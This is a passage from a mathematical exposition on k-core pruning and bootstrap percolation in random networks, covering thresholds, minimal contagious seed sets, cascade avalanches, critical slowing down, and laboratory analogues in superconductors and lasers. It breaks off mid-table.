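The derivation above is incomplete because it treats a node's surroundings as a tree. That is accurate only out to a limited distance, whereas a node's membership in the core can depend on the whole network. If a node's surroundings don't provide enough support within ten steps, pruning removes it within about ten rounds. If they do, pruning that starts further away might still reach the node and remove it. Pittel and colleagues gave the tree argument themselves and conceded "some serious gaps and leaps of faith". They could make it rigorous below the threshold but saw no way to do so above it.

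Pittel and colleagues proved the result by studying a slower form of pruning, which picks one random node with fewer than k links, deletes those links and repeats. The number of nodes of each degree below k and the number of remaining links are enough to predict how this pruning continues. They showed that these counts stay close to the solution of a set of differential equations. They then proved that, with probability approaching 1 as the network grows, the network has no k-core below the threshold and has one of the predicted size above it.

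Their third theorem shows that when links are added one at a time, the core almost certainly never has a size between any fixed positive fraction of the network and just below its predicted size when it first appears. Small cores do not occur either, so a single link takes the 3-core from no nodes to about 27% of them.

*Explosive appearance of cores and bootstrap percolation on lattices* (2025) credits Łuczak with the earlier proof that the k-core already holds a positive fraction of the nodes when it first appears. His lower bound was only 0.0002 of the nodes, because he only needed to show that the fraction was positive. Molloy and Reed had used a computer-aided calculation to place the threshold for k = 3 between 3.35 and 3.59.

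Interest in the threshold came partly from graph colouring, which assigns colours to nodes so that no two neighbours share a colour. If a graph has no k-core, k colours are enough. Pruning removes every node, and if the nodes are put back in reverse order, each one joins at most k − 1 neighbours already in place, which leaves a colour free. Chvátal used this to show that three colours are enough for a large random graph with mean degree 2.88. The exact threshold extends the argument to any mean degree below 3.351.

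The shorter proof by Janson and Luczak replaces the differential equations with balls in bins. Each node is a bin, and each of its link-ends is a ball. A bin is light if it holds fewer than k balls and heavy otherwise. Each pruning step removes a random ball from a light bin, along with the ball at the other end of its link. This second ball is equally likely to be any of the remaining balls.

Janson and Luczak then change the bookkeeping. All balls vanish independently at the same rate. Whenever an unpainted ball vanishes, they paint a random unpainted ball in a light bin red to stand for the other end of its link. Red balls stay in their bins until they vanish too, but no longer count as link-ends. When a fraction q of all the balls remains, two counts are easy to calculate:

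- The number of balls in each bin is Poisson-distributed with mean cq, so the heavy bins hold about ncq·P(Poisson(cq) ≥ k − 1) balls, none of them red.
- Unpainted balls go out of use two at a time, so about ncq² of them remain in the whole system.

Pruning ends when no unpainted balls remain in light bins, which happens when the two counts are equal. Cancelling ncq leaves q = P(Poisson(cq) ≥ k − 1), the same equation as for y. Since q starts at 1 and falls, the process stops at the largest solution. This proof also works for random graphs with other degree distributions, provided very high degrees are rare enough.

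Riordan instead closed the gap in the tree argument directly. He found a property that depends only on a node's surroundings within a limited distance and holds for almost as many nodes as the formula predicts for the core. With near certainty, every node with this property is the root of a tree whose inner nodes all have at least k neighbours and whose outermost nodes all have the property too. Together, these trees form a subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours, so all its nodes belong to the core.

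Later work describes the random variation around the predicted values. Janson and Luczak (2008) show that the number of links at which the core first appears is approximately normally distributed, with a spread on the order of √n links, and that the core's size is also approximately normal at any fixed mean degree above the threshold. Anastos, Erde and colleagues (2025), in *A short proof of a central limit theorem*, prove the second result more simply, but only for denser graphs. Their proof requires the pruned nodes to fall into small separate pieces, which they can guarantee for k = 3 only when c is above about 6.02. They expect it to hold down to the true threshold.

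### Other degree distributions and random damage

Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes extended the equations to any degree distribution in *k-core organization of complex networks* (2006), and included random damage that leaves each node in place with probability p. Let w_d be the fraction of nodes with degree d. Since a random link leads to a node of degree d with probability dw_d/c,

$$y = p\sum_d \frac{d\,w_d}{c}\,P(\text{Binomial}(d-1,\,y) \ge k-1).$$

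The core then holds a fraction

$$p\sum_d w_d\,P(\text{Binomial}(d,\,y) \ge k)$$

of the original nodes. As before, the threshold is the point where the positive solutions merge and vanish.

In the network where every node has four neighbours, the first equation for k = 3 reduces to y = p(3y² − 2y³), or 1/p = 3y − 2y² once we divide by py. The right side has a maximum of 9/8, at y = 3/4, so a core can exist only if p is at least 8/9. Putting p = 8/9 and y = 3/4 into the second formula gives a core of 21/32 of the nodes. The values 8/9 and 21/32 are the threshold and the jump given earlier for this network.

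In an Erdős–Rényi graph, random damage lowers the mean degree from c to pc. A graph with a mean degree of 10 therefore loses its innermost core, the 7-core, when 1.2% of its nodes have been removed, its 5-core at 32%, its 3-core at about 66%, and its giant component at 90%. Dorogovtsev and colleagues call this order counterintuitive because the most densely connected part of the network disappears first.

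They found both the jump and the square root whenever such damage destroys a k-core with k ≥ 3, as long as the average number of second neighbours stays finite as the network grows. This condition can fail in networks with heavy-tailed degree distributions.

The equations also assume that links pair nodes at random, given their degrees. Dorogovtsev and colleagues tested this on a map of the Internet's routers. They calculated from the degrees alone that the innermost core should have k = 10, but direct pruning of the same map had found cores up to k = 32. They attribute the difference to correlations between the degrees of linked routers, so a calculation based on even an exact list of degrees can badly underestimate how deep the cores of a real network go.

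## How many seeds tip a random network

In an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree 5, where a node needs three active neighbours to activate, randomly seeding 13.6% of the nodes leaves about 24% of the network active. Seeding 13.7% leaves about 78% active. In a network of a million nodes, those 1,000 extra seeds add about 540,000 active nodes. The calculation resembles the one for the k-core, but it follows activation spreading from the seeds instead of the removal of nodes.

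### The equation for the active fraction

As before, Z is the probability that a random link leads to a node that becomes active without help from the near node, f is the fraction of seeds, and w_d is the fraction of nodes with degree d. The far node must be a seed or have at least r active neighbours among its other links, so for any degree distribution Baxter and colleagues obtain

$$Z = f + (1-f)\sum_d \frac{d\,w_d}{c}\,P(\text{Binomial}(d-1,\,Z) \ge r).$$

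The count must exclude the near node. Otherwise, two inactive neighbours that are each one short of the threshold would be treated as activating each other.

A node picked at random can draw on all d of its neighbours, so the active fraction is

$$f + (1-f)\sum_d w_d\,P(\text{Binomial}(d,\,Z) \ge r).$$

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, both numbers of links follow the same Poisson distribution, so the two formulas agree and Z is itself the active fraction:

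$$Z = f + (1-f)\,P(\text{Poisson}(cZ) \ge r).$$

Repeated substitution starting from Z = f also solves this equation. With c = 5, r = 3 and f = 0.10, Z rises to 0.113, 0.118 and 0.120, and settles at 0.121. This is the smallest solution, whereas in pruning the values fall to the largest.

| Seeds | Active at the end | Nodes activated per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 12.1% | 0.2 |
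| 13% | 19.9% | 0.5 |
| 13.6% | 24.2% | 0.8 |
| 13.7% | 78.5% | 4.7 |

At f = 0.10 the equation has three solutions, at 12%, 44% and 75%. Activation starts at 10% and stops at 12%, the lowest solution. Adding seeds raises the lowest solution and lowers the middle one, until they merge at 26% when f is 13.66%. With any more seeds, only the top solution is left, and activation climbs to 78%. The square-root law holds just below the jump, so raising the seed fraction from 13.6% to 13.66% adds two percentage points of active nodes. After the jump, about half of the nodes that are still inactive have fewer than three neighbours, so no cascade could have activated them.

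Janson and colleagues proved that the final size of the active set in an Erdős–Rényi graph with r = 3 jumps in this way at any fixed mean degree above 4.5.

### Active nodes connect before the jump

Baxter and colleagues find that whenever the active fraction jumps, the active nodes have already formed a giant component. This component grows from zero, at first in proportion to the distance past the threshold at which it appears.

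If one newly active node links two clusters of 1,000 active nodes each, the largest cluster doubles in size while the number of active nodes rises by one. The active fraction therefore does not reveal this transition. Detecting it requires knowing which active nodes are linked, as well as how many there are.

In the network with mean degree 5, the seeds alone would form a giant component only if they made up 20% of the nodes, since each seed would then have one other seed as a neighbour on average. The jump comes at 13.66%, so the nodes activated along the way connect the clusters earlier. Each has at least three active neighbours and can therefore join up to three clusters. With the correction by Di Muro and colleagues, the giant component appears with fewer seeds than Baxter and colleagues calculated.

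### Denser networks tip with a smaller share of seeds

At a fixed mean degree, the seeds must make up a fixed share of the network. If their share shrinks to zero as the network grows, they activate almost no other nodes. When the mean degree grows too, a vanishing share can be enough. Janson and colleagues express the threshold through two quantities, which in terms of the mean degree c are

$$t_c = n\left(\frac{(r-1)!}{c^{\,r}}\right)^{1/(r-1)}, \qquad a_c = \left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)t_c.$$

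The subscript c stands for "critical". The threshold number of random seeds is a_c, and a cascade that starts with slightly fewer seeds stops at about t_c active nodes.

Their theorem covers link probabilities much larger than 1/n and much smaller than n^(−1/r). The mean degree must therefore grow without limit, but more slowly than n^(1−1/r), which is 1,000 for a million nodes and r = 2. If the number of seeds is a fixed percentage below a_c, the final active set is at most r/(r − 1) times as large as the seed set, which is twice as large for r = 2 and 1.5 times as large for r = 3. If the number of seeds is a fixed percentage above a_c, almost every node activates. Both results hold with probability approaching 1 as the network grows.

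For r = 2, the threshold simplifies to a_c = n/(2c²). In a network of a million nodes with mean degree 20, t_c is 2,500 and a_c is 1,250, or one node in 800. With a seeds, where a is below a_c, the final size is

$$t_c\left(1-\sqrt{1-a/a_c}\right),$$

so 1,125 seeds, 10% below the threshold, end with about 1,710 active nodes. With 1,375 seeds, 10% above it, essentially the whole network activates.

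These formulas are approximations for large mean degrees. As a check, the equation for Z gives a threshold of 1,296 seeds for this network and a final size of about 1,670 from 1,125 seeds. So 1,375 seeds are only 6% above the threshold, but they still tip the network about 99% of the time, according to Janson and colleagues' formula for the random variation.

The approximation is poor at low mean degrees. With c = 5 and r = 3, a_c is 8.4% of the nodes, but the jump is at 13.66%. The limit on growth below the threshold also fails. Seeding 13.6% of the nodes leaves 24.2% active, which is 1.8 times the number of seeds and exceeds the limit of 1.5.

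The number of seeds needed to tip a network also depends strongly on the number of links. For r = 2, doubling the mean degree cuts the required seeds to about a quarter. In the million-node network, 1,000 random seeds activate few other nodes at mean degree 20 and nearly all of them at mean degree 24. The number of seeds alone is therefore a poor guide to how close a network is to tipping if people keep adding links. Raising the activation threshold increases the number of seeds needed. If each node needs three active neighbours instead of two, the network with mean degree 20 takes about 12,200 seeds to tip.

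Some nodes may stay inactive even after a successful cascade, and nearly all of these have fewer than r neighbours. With r = 2 and mean degree 20, the expected number of such nodes in a network of a million is 0.04, so usually none are left over. At mean degree 10, the expected number is about 500.

The theorem does not cover very dense networks. When the link probability is of order n^(−1/r), a small, fixed number of seeds may or may not activate the whole network, depending on chance in the first few steps. When the link probability is much larger than that, any r seeds are almost certain to activate the whole network.

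### Following one active node at a time

The proof uses the marking procedure described earlier, which processes active nodes one at a time and activates a node at its r-th mark. After it has processed t nodes, any other node has ct/n marks on average. While that average is small, the expected number of nodes with at least r marks is about

$$\frac{n}{r!}\left(\frac{ct}{n}\right)^r.$$

Adding the a seeds gives the number of active nodes so far, and subtracting t gives the number still waiting for processing. The cascade ends when none are waiting. For r = 2, each processed node activates about t/t_c others, so early on the queue gets shorter. It is shortest at t = t_c, where each processed node activates one other on average. By then, the processed nodes have activated about t_c/r others, so the number waiting is

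$$a + \frac{t_c}{r} - t_c = a - a_c.$$

If this is positive, the queue does not empty at the bottleneck, and it grows after that. The same argument works for larger r, but activations are rarer at first and their rate then rises faster.

Here are the expected numbers for the million-node network with mean degree 20 and r = 2, calculated without the approximation for small averages:

| Active nodes processed | Nodes activated so far | Waiting, with 1,125 seeds | Waiting, with 1,375 seeds |
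|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,125 | 1,375 |
| 500 | 50 | 675 | 925 |
| 1,000 | 197 | 322 | 572 |
| 1,500 | 441 | 66 | 316 |
| 2,000 | 778 | ended at about 1,670 | 153 |
| 2,500 | 1,207 | – | 82 |
| 3,000 | 1,727 | – | 102 |
| 5,000 | 4,672 | – | 1,047 |
| 10,000 | 17,499 | – | 8,874 |

The larger cascade comes within about 80 nodes of dying out. Janson and colleagues make the argument a proof by using the independence of the marks to show that the actual counts stay close to the expected numbers throughout.

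They also consider adding random seeds one at a time, letting each cascade finish before adding the next. Just before the seed that tips the network, only about t_c nodes are active. In the example, that is roughly 2,600 nodes, or 0.26% of the network, and the next seed activates almost all the rest.

Outside influence can tip the network without creating seeds. If each intervention gives one random node a single mark, as if one of its neighbours were active, Janson and colleagues show that tipping takes about c × a_c marks, the same number that a_c seeds would produce. In the example this is about 25,000 marks. Only about 300 nodes would get two of them by chance and activate directly, far fewer than the 1,250 seeds needed otherwise.

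*A simple proof of almost percolation on G(n,p)* (Kang and Makai, 2016) gives a second proof, based on the marginal nodes, which have r − 1 marks and need only one more. Near the bottleneck, the example has about 50,000 of them. Any two nodes are linked with probability one in 50,000, so a marginal node has one marginal neighbour on average, which is the point at which a random graph acquires a giant component. Slightly past this point, activating any one node in the giant component activates all of it, and almost every other node follows within two more rounds. Kang and Makai also show that the probability of the wrong outcome is exponentially small once the number of seeds is far enough above or below the threshold.

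### Seeds chosen on purpose

Everything so far assumes random seeds. Someone who can see the links and choose the seeds may need far fewer. A set of seeds that activates the whole network is called a contagious set, and the question is how small one can be.

In a large random network where every node has degree 5 and needs three active neighbours to activate, randomly chosen seeds activate the whole network once they exceed 27.5% of the nodes. Guggiola and Semerjian (2014), in *Minimal contagious sets in random regular graphs*, calculated that one-sixth of the nodes (16.7%) is enough if the seeds are well chosen.

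Activating the whole network requires at least one-sixth of the nodes as seeds. Each seed creates at most five links between active and inactive nodes. When another node activates, at least three of these links are removed, because they now join two active nodes, and at most two new ones are added. The number of such links therefore falls by at least one with each activation, and since it cannot go below zero, there can be at most five activations per seed.

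This lower limit holds for every network in which all nodes have degree 5. The conjecture that a random network of this kind reaches the limit comes from the cavity method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Mathematicians have since proved many of the method's predictions. By the threshold mapping, the same numbers apply to the network's 3-core. Deleting 27.5% of the nodes at random destroys the 3-core, but 16.7% is enough if they are the right nodes.

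The result is better established for degree 3 and an activation threshold of 2, where the seeds must include a node from every loop, as on the prism. Guggiola and Semerjian cite a proof that well-chosen seeds making up a quarter of the nodes are enough in large random networks, compared with half for random seeds.

In the denser networks, the gap arises because there are so many possible seed sets. Angel and Kolesnik (2017), in *Large deviations for subcritical bootstrap percolation on the random graph*, calculate the probability that a random set below the threshold tips the network. For 625 random seeds in the million-node example, which is half of a_c, their formula gives a probability below 10^(−80). But there are more than 10^2200 ways to choose 625 nodes out of a million, so on average more than 10^2000 of those sets would tip the network.

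An average of this kind can help rule out tipping sets of a given size, but it does not prove that a typical network has one, because a few exceptional networks could contain most of them. In the example, the expected number of tipping sets is below one for sets of fewer than roughly 90 seeds, so much smaller sets almost certainly do not exist. Angel and Kolesnik use this kind of count to prove a general lower limit on the size of tipping sets.

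*Contagious Sets in Random Graphs* (Feige, Krivelevich and Reichman, 2016) shows that small contagious sets exist by giving a method for finding them. For r = 2, the method starts with an arbitrary set of seeds and looks at their neighbours, each of which needs only one more active neighbour. Some of these nodes are linked to one another, and one more seed in a linked group activates the whole group. The method therefore puts its next seeds in the largest groups, then repeats this with the neighbours of the newly active nodes. With 500 initial seeds in the million-node example, there would be about 10,000 such neighbours, including roughly 670 linked pairs, 110 groups of three and 30 larger groups. A seed in a group of three immediately activates the two other nodes, whereas a random seed at this stage activates, on average, a fraction of one other node.

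With this method, Feige and colleagues prove that the smallest contagious set is smaller than a_c by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the mean degree. The result concerns the limit of large mean degrees and is of little use for ordinary ones. For r = 2, they guarantee a contagious set of at most 13n/(c² log₂ c) nodes, which is below n/(2c²) only if the mean degree exceeds 67 million. At mean degree 20, the theory shows only that the smallest set has between roughly 90 nodes and the 1,296 that random seeding takes.

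The contrast is sharpest where two nodes suffice. Angel and Kolesnik (2016), in *Thresholds for contagious sets in random graphs*, located the link probability above which some set of just r nodes almost certainly activates the whole network. For r = 2, the corresponding mean degree is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{4\ln n}},$$

or 135 for a million nodes. Random seeding at that mean degree takes about 28 seeds. A random pair tips the network with a probability of about one in a trillion, but a million nodes form half a trillion pairs. Above the threshold, it becomes very likely that at least one of them works.

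Keeping the number of active nodes at half the threshold for random seeds therefore makes an accidental cascade extremely unlikely, but it does not rule out a cascade from deliberately chosen seeds.

The difficulty of finding the best set also offers little protection. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey, reports that for r ≥ 3 it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a contagious set of a given size, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. But an attacker only needs a small set, which doesn't have to be the smallest. On most random graphs, the method of Feige and colleagues quickly finds one within a constant factor of the minimum. In *On Minimal Sets to Destroy the k-Core in Random Networks*, Schmidt, Pfister and Zdeborová (2018) analysed a fast algorithm called CoreHD and used it to show that contagious sets can be smaller than earlier bounds implied. They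 also proposed another simple rule that beat all the local methods known at the time on the networks they considered.

To do better than a random choice of seeds, an attacker needs to know which nodes are linked. The nodes of an Erdős–Rényi graph are interchangeable until the links are known, so a set chosen without that knowledge has the same chance of tipping the network as a random set of the same size.

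## How a cascade spreads from nodes that are one step from flipping

A node is marginal if it will flip when one more of its neighbours does. In pruning, a marginal node has exactly k neighbours left. In activation, it is inactive and has r − 1 active neighbours. Researchers call these nodes corona nodes in work on k-cores and subcritical nodes in work on bootstrap percolation. The equations so far give the outcome of a cascade but little information about how it spreads. The spread depends on the marginal nodes, because only they can flip when a single neighbour does.

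### Clusters that fall together

When two marginal nodes are neighbours, removing either one also removes the other. A whole connected group of marginal nodes is therefore removed once any member loses a neighbour, which Goltsev and colleagues call the domino principle. In the six-node network of the first section, A, B, C and D each have exactly three neighbours in the 3-core, so the core is a single marginal cluster and deleting D destroyed all of it.

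On a locally tree-like network, the avalanche stops at the edge of the cluster. The nodes around it have at least k + 1 neighbours in the core and lose only one each, so they stay, although some become marginal. If the network has short loops, a node can be linked to two members of the same cluster, and it can then lose both neighbours and drop out without having been marginal.

The size of the clusters depends on how often marginal nodes are linked to each other. We can measure this with the branching factor b, the average number of flips that each flip causes in the next step. Take the 3-core of an Erdős–Rényi graph and follow a link inside it. The node at the far end has at least two supporting neighbours besides the one we came from, and it is marginal if it has exactly two. Its removal would then take support from those two. With x again the average number of neighbours that can support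 a node,

$$b = 2\,\frac{P(\text{Poisson}(x)=2)}{P(\text{Poisson}(x)\ge 2)} = \frac{x^2}{e^x-1-x}.$$

When b is below 1, the marginal clusters are finite. Setting b = 1 gives e^x = 1 + x + x², the same equation that gave the threshold for k = 3. The core therefore disappears exactly where its marginal nodes would join into a giant cluster. Goltsev and colleagues derive this result for every k ≥ 3 and for other degree distributions, provided the average number of second neighbours is finite.

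Activation has the same property. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with seed fraction f and active fraction Z, the branching factor is

$$b = c\,(1-f)\,P(\text{Poisson}(cZ)=r-1).$$

In the network with mean degree 5 and an activation threshold of 3, b is 0.45 when 10% of nodes are seeds, 0.80 at 13% and 0.94 at 13.6%. It reaches 1 at 13.66%, where the active fraction jumps. Kang and Makai's proof for denser networks uses the same condition.

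### How far one removal reaches

Suppose a fraction q of the core's nodes are marginal. A random core node then has kq marginal neighbours on average, and each of them starts a chain of 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) removals. Taking one random node out of the core therefore removes, on average,

$$\frac{kq}{1-b}$$

others. For the 3-core of an Erdős–Rényi graph, this gives:

| Mean degree minus threshold | Branching factor | Other nodes removed, on average | Cutoff in cluster size |
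|---|---|---|---|
| 0.649 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 24 | 206 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 81 | 2,100 |

The first row is for the network with mean degree 4. Close to the threshold, the average avalanche size grows as one over the square root of the distance to the threshold, so it has no upper limit in an infinite network. This growth also explains the square-root law for the core's size. When the mean degree is 0.01 above the threshold, deleting a random 0.01% of the nodes shrinks the core by about 0.25%, because most of the loss comes from clusters attached to the deleted nodes.

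Averages hide how uneven the avalanches are. Goltsev and colleagues find that a random marginal node belongs to a cluster of s nodes with probability

$$\Pi(s) \propto s^{-3/2}\,e^{-s/s^*}$$

when s is large. The number of clusters of size s falls faster, as s^(−5/2), because a larger cluster contains more nodes that a random choice could hit. Clusters much larger than the cutoff s* are very rare. For k = 3, s* is close to 1/(1 − b)², or about 2.1 divided by the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance doubles the cutoff.

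At the threshold, cluster sizes have no cutoff. About 17% of marginal nodes belong to clusters of more than 100 nodes, and 1.7% to clusters of more than 10,000. *Dynamics of k-core percolation* (2008) obtains the same power of 3/2 from an exact calculation of avalanche sizes for the 3-core of a tree-like network with four neighbours per node.

Lee, Jo and Kahng (2016), in *Critical behavior of k-core percolation*, checked this by simulating Erdős–Rényi graphs with up to 25.6 million nodes. They removed one random node from the 3-core, pruned, and recorded how many others fell. At the threshold, the avalanches formed two separate groups. Most were small compared with the network and followed the 3/2 law, while the rest destroyed the entire core. In the largest graphs, the small avalanches removed at most on the order of 10,000 nodes, and those that destroyed the core removed about 27% of the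 network, or nearly 7 million nodes.

Goltsev and colleagues estimated that the largest marginal cluster at the threshold has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, but in the simulations the cutoff size for avalanches that leave the core standing grew as √n. For 25.6 million nodes, these are about 87,000 and 5,000, leaving out constant factors. A likely reason for the difference is that random graphs of the same size have slightly different thresholds. The spread is about 1/√n in mean degree, so a typical graph is about that far from its own threshold. A cutoff proportional to one over that distance is then on the order of √n.

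### Pruning round by round

A cascade's duration depends on how we count time. Usually, each round of removals counts as one time step. *Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems* (2024) calls this measure artificial but convenient, since one could also assume that nodes fail the instant they lose their support. To convert steps into hours or days, we need to know how quickly a real node reacts.

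Baxter and colleagues followed the pruning of Erdős–Rényi graphs in this way, using exact equations for an infinite network and simulations with 100 million nodes. Let δ be the gap between the mean degree and the threshold of 3.35091887 for k = 3.

Above the threshold, the number of nodes removed per round eventually decays exponentially, as e^(−t/τ), with

$$\tau = \frac{1.452}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

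Each round removes b times as many nodes as the one before. When b is just below 1, the number of rounds it takes for removals to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7), τ, is about 1/(1 − b). This takes 14.5 rounds at a distance of 0.01 from the transition and 145 rounds at 0.0001. Physicists call this delay critical slowing down.

Exactly at the threshold, the number of nodes removed in round t falls as 1/t² rather than exponentially, and the branching factor approaches 1 as 1 − 2/t. The equation for x puts this number at roughly 1.2/t² of the original nodes, or 0.012% in round 100. The core takes ten times as many rounds to get ten times closer to its final size.

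Below the threshold, pruning destroys the whole network after about

$$T = \frac{9.133}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

rounds. This is 29 rounds for δ = 0.1, 91 for δ = 0.01, and about 2,000 for δ = 0.00002. In a network of 100 million nodes, a gap of 0.00002 amounts to 1,000 links out of 168 million.

Most of this time goes into a plateau, a long stretch in which the network barely shrinks because x lingers near 1.793, where its two solutions merged. Let u be the difference between x and 1.793. Expanding the equation for x around this point shows that each round lowers x by about

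$$0.535\,\delta + 0.221\,u^2.$$

The first term is the effect of the missing links. The second comes from the curvature of the equation and is tiny while u is near zero. Adding up the time needed to pass through this bottleneck gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{du}{0.535\,\delta+0.221\,u^2} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{0.535\times 0.221\,\delta}} \approx \frac{9.13}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

The limits can be infinite because x passes quickly through values far from the bottleneck. The same two coefficients give the 1.45 in the formula for τ. T is 2π times τ at the same distance, and Baxter and colleagues expect this ratio in any transition where two solutions merge in this way. Their fits gave ratios of 6.29 for k = 3 and 6.28 for k = 5.

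The table follows the equations for a network with a mean degree of 3.251, which is 0.1 below the threshold.

| Round | Nodes left | Removed in this round | Relative to the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 36.9% | – |
| 2 | 51.0% | 12.0% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 3.2% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 27.1% | 1.5% | 0.92 |
| 13 | 22.9% | 1.4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 18.5% | 1.5% | 1.05 |
| 20 | 11.3% | 2.0% | 1.09 |
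| 23 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.70 |

By round 27, about 20 nodes in a million remain. At this distance from the threshold, the plateau is only a slower middle section, and the network still loses 1.4% of its original nodes in the slowest round. As δ shrinks, the slowest rate falls in proportion to δ, while the plateau's duration grows only as 1/√δ. With δ = 0.00002 and 100 million nodes, the network loses about 290 nodes per round at the midpoint, when 27 million remain.

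### What ends the plateau

Each removal uses up a marginal node, but it also takes a neighbour from stronger nodes, which can make them marginal. Baxter and colleagues show how this balance changes over the plateau. At first b is slightly below 1, so each round removes slightly fewer nodes than the last, and the cascade appears to be dying out. But the network keeps getting sparser, and a growing share of the remaining links lead to marginal nodes.

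About halfway through the plateau, b reaches 1. At that point, the fewest nodes are being removed per round and a giant cluster of marginal nodes forms. Pruning will reach this cluster and spread through it, so in an infinite network collapse is certain from then on. The number of nodes removed then grows each round, slowly at first, and falls only at the very end, when few nodes are left.

For k = 3 at b = 1, each of the two neighbours that a falling node still has is marginal with probability 1/2. The node therefore brings down no others with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Some branches of the cascade constantly die out, while others split and replace them. In the simulations, the measured proportions varied most near the middle of the plateau, when the fewest nodes were falling.

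So few nodes are short of support during the plateau that someone who can identify them could stop the cascade by adding a small number of links. In a million-node network with δ = 0.01, about 1,400 nodes are due for removal in the slowest round, and nearly all of them are short by one neighbour. Linking them in 700 pairs would end the pruning, with about 27% of the network still in place. Raising the network above the threshold before the cascade would have taken about 5,000 random links. However, the remaining core would have a branching factor of about 1, so a later removal could set off another collapse.

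### Cascades that begin with one node

The pruning described above starts with many nodes across the network dropping out at once. In *Universal mechanism for hybrid percolation transitions*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2017) instead removed one node from a 3-core exactly at its threshold. Some of these removals destroyed the core, and all of those collapses had two stages. In the first, b stayed close to 1 for a long time. In the second, b rose well above 1 and the rest of the core disappeared within a few steps.

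A two-step model of contagion can explain how the cascade spreads. Contact with an infected node either infects a healthy node or weakens it, and a weakened node is easier to infect at the next contact. In a k-core, a node with exactly k neighbours corresponds to a healthy node, since losing one neighbour is enough to remove it. A node that starts with more neighbours becomes a weakened node when removals have reduced it to k. At first, the cascade spreads almost entirely through nodes that started with exactly k neighbours. It leaves weakened nodes behind but very rarely reaches them again until enough have accumulated. Each removal then causes more than one other.

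A rough count gives the length of the first stage. A cascade with b = 1 that has survived for t steps has flipped on the order of t² nodes and weakened a similar number. The chance that its next link leads to a weakened node is then about t²/n, which raises b by about the same amount. This excess is so small that it matters only after many steps, when t × t²/n is about 1. The first stage therefore lasts on the order of n^(1/3) steps and leaves on the order of n^(2/3) weakened nodes.

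For a million nodes, n^(1/3) is 100 steps and n^(2/3) is 10,000 nodes, or 1% of the network. For a billion nodes, the figures are 1,000 steps and 0.1%. The actual numbers depend on constant factors that differ between models. Lee and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.35 for the duration in the contagion model, and earlier 3-core simulations by Lee, Jo and Kahng gave 0.33. The two stages also appeared in Watts's threshold model, with a threshold of 16% of a node's neighbours, and in a model of two interdependent networks.

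Lee and colleagues attribute the second stage to long loops, which every finite random graph contains. The equations of Baxter and colleagues produce a plateau and a collapse in an infinite network without any loops. The two accounts differ because their cascades start differently. If a cascade starts from one node, two of its branches can meet at a weakened node only by closing a loop. If it starts from a fixed share of the nodes, branches with different origins can meet without one.

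The starting point also affects how long the slow stage lasts. In *Two golden times in two-step contagion models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017) simulated cascades from a fixed share of seeds at the threshold and found that the length of the slow stage grew as n to a power slightly above 1/4. The formula for T suggests a power of exactly 1/4, because a network at the nominal threshold is typically about 1/√n away from its own threshold. The measured powers differed between the contagion model, k-core pruning and the threshold model, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether all three approach 1/4 in larger networks.

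Both groups call the slow stage a "golden time" for intervention. A thousandfold increase in the number of nodes makes this stage only ten times longer if the cascade starts from one node, and about six times longer if it starts from a fixed share of the nodes.

### Plateaus in the laboratory

Physicists have measured similar plateaus in two laboratory systems. Both combine an abrupt transition with feedback that amplifies small changes, but neither is a k-core, because their parts do not respond to a count of neighbours.

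The first system consists of two superconducting films. A superconductor carries current without resistance as long as it is cold enough and the current is not too strong. In *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024) stacked two layers of indium oxide, each patterned as a grid of up to 416 × 416 segments. The material between the layers blocked current but conducted heat, so heat from a segment with resistance made it harder for segments in the other layer to become superconducting.

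With both layers in the resistive state, the experimenters suddenly lowered the current to just below the critical value. The resistance fell a little, stayed almost constant for up to thousands of seconds, and then dropped to zero. Heat takes less than a millionth of a second to act between the layers, so the delay cannot come from any single step. The plateau's duration scaled as one over the square root of the distance to the critical current, as in k-core pruning. It also scaled as the number of segments to the power 1/3. In small samples the feedback was too weak, so the resistance changed smoothly.

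Gross and colleagues estimated the branching factor by dividing each change in resistance by the change before it, rather than by counting how many segments each switching segment affected. The average was 1 at the critical current, below 1 at higher currents, and above 1 at lower currents.

A ratio near 1 is weak evidence on its own, because any quantity that changes at an almost constant rate has successive changes of almost equal size, whether or not one element is flipping another. The crossing at the critical current and the two power laws are stronger evidence because cascade theory predicts them together.

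The second experiment shows that the plateau depends little on a network. In *The Spontaneous Cascading Mechanism Behind Critical Phenomena in Self-Coupled Lasers*, Wang, Kfir-Cohen and colleagues (2025) fed the output of an ordinary laser diode back to its power supply. A computer read the output power, calculated a new current from it, and repeated this until the output settled. When the added current was proportional to the output, the laser turned on gradually. With a suitable nonlinear rule, it switched on abruptly at one current and off abruptly at another.

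To produce a plateau, they set the current slightly too low to keep the laser on, then switched the laser on with a brief pulse. The light remained almost steady for many iterations before going out. The plateau's duration followed a power law with an exponent of 0.50, and the ratio of successive changes in power approached 1 at the critical current.

This laser has one output and one feedback rule, so it has no separate nodes that could flip each other. Like pruning, it involves a repeated calculation in which each value determines the next, and a bottleneck where a stable state has just vanished. The experiment confirms that such a bottleneck produces the square-root law. Because this happens without a network, a plateau of the right shape does not prove that a cascade is spreading through one.

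### Do all these cascades follow the same laws?

Physicists assign transitions to the same universality class when they share exponents, even if their details differ. In *Hybrid spinodals for long-range cascades* (2024), Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues propose two classes for cascades in which one flip can affect others at any distance. The classes differ in whether the rules stay the same when the two states swap roles everywhere. A magnet without an external field has this symmetry because "up" and "down" are interchangeable, but pruning lacks it because removed nodes never return.

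| Quantity | Without the symmetry | With the symmetry |
|---|---|---|
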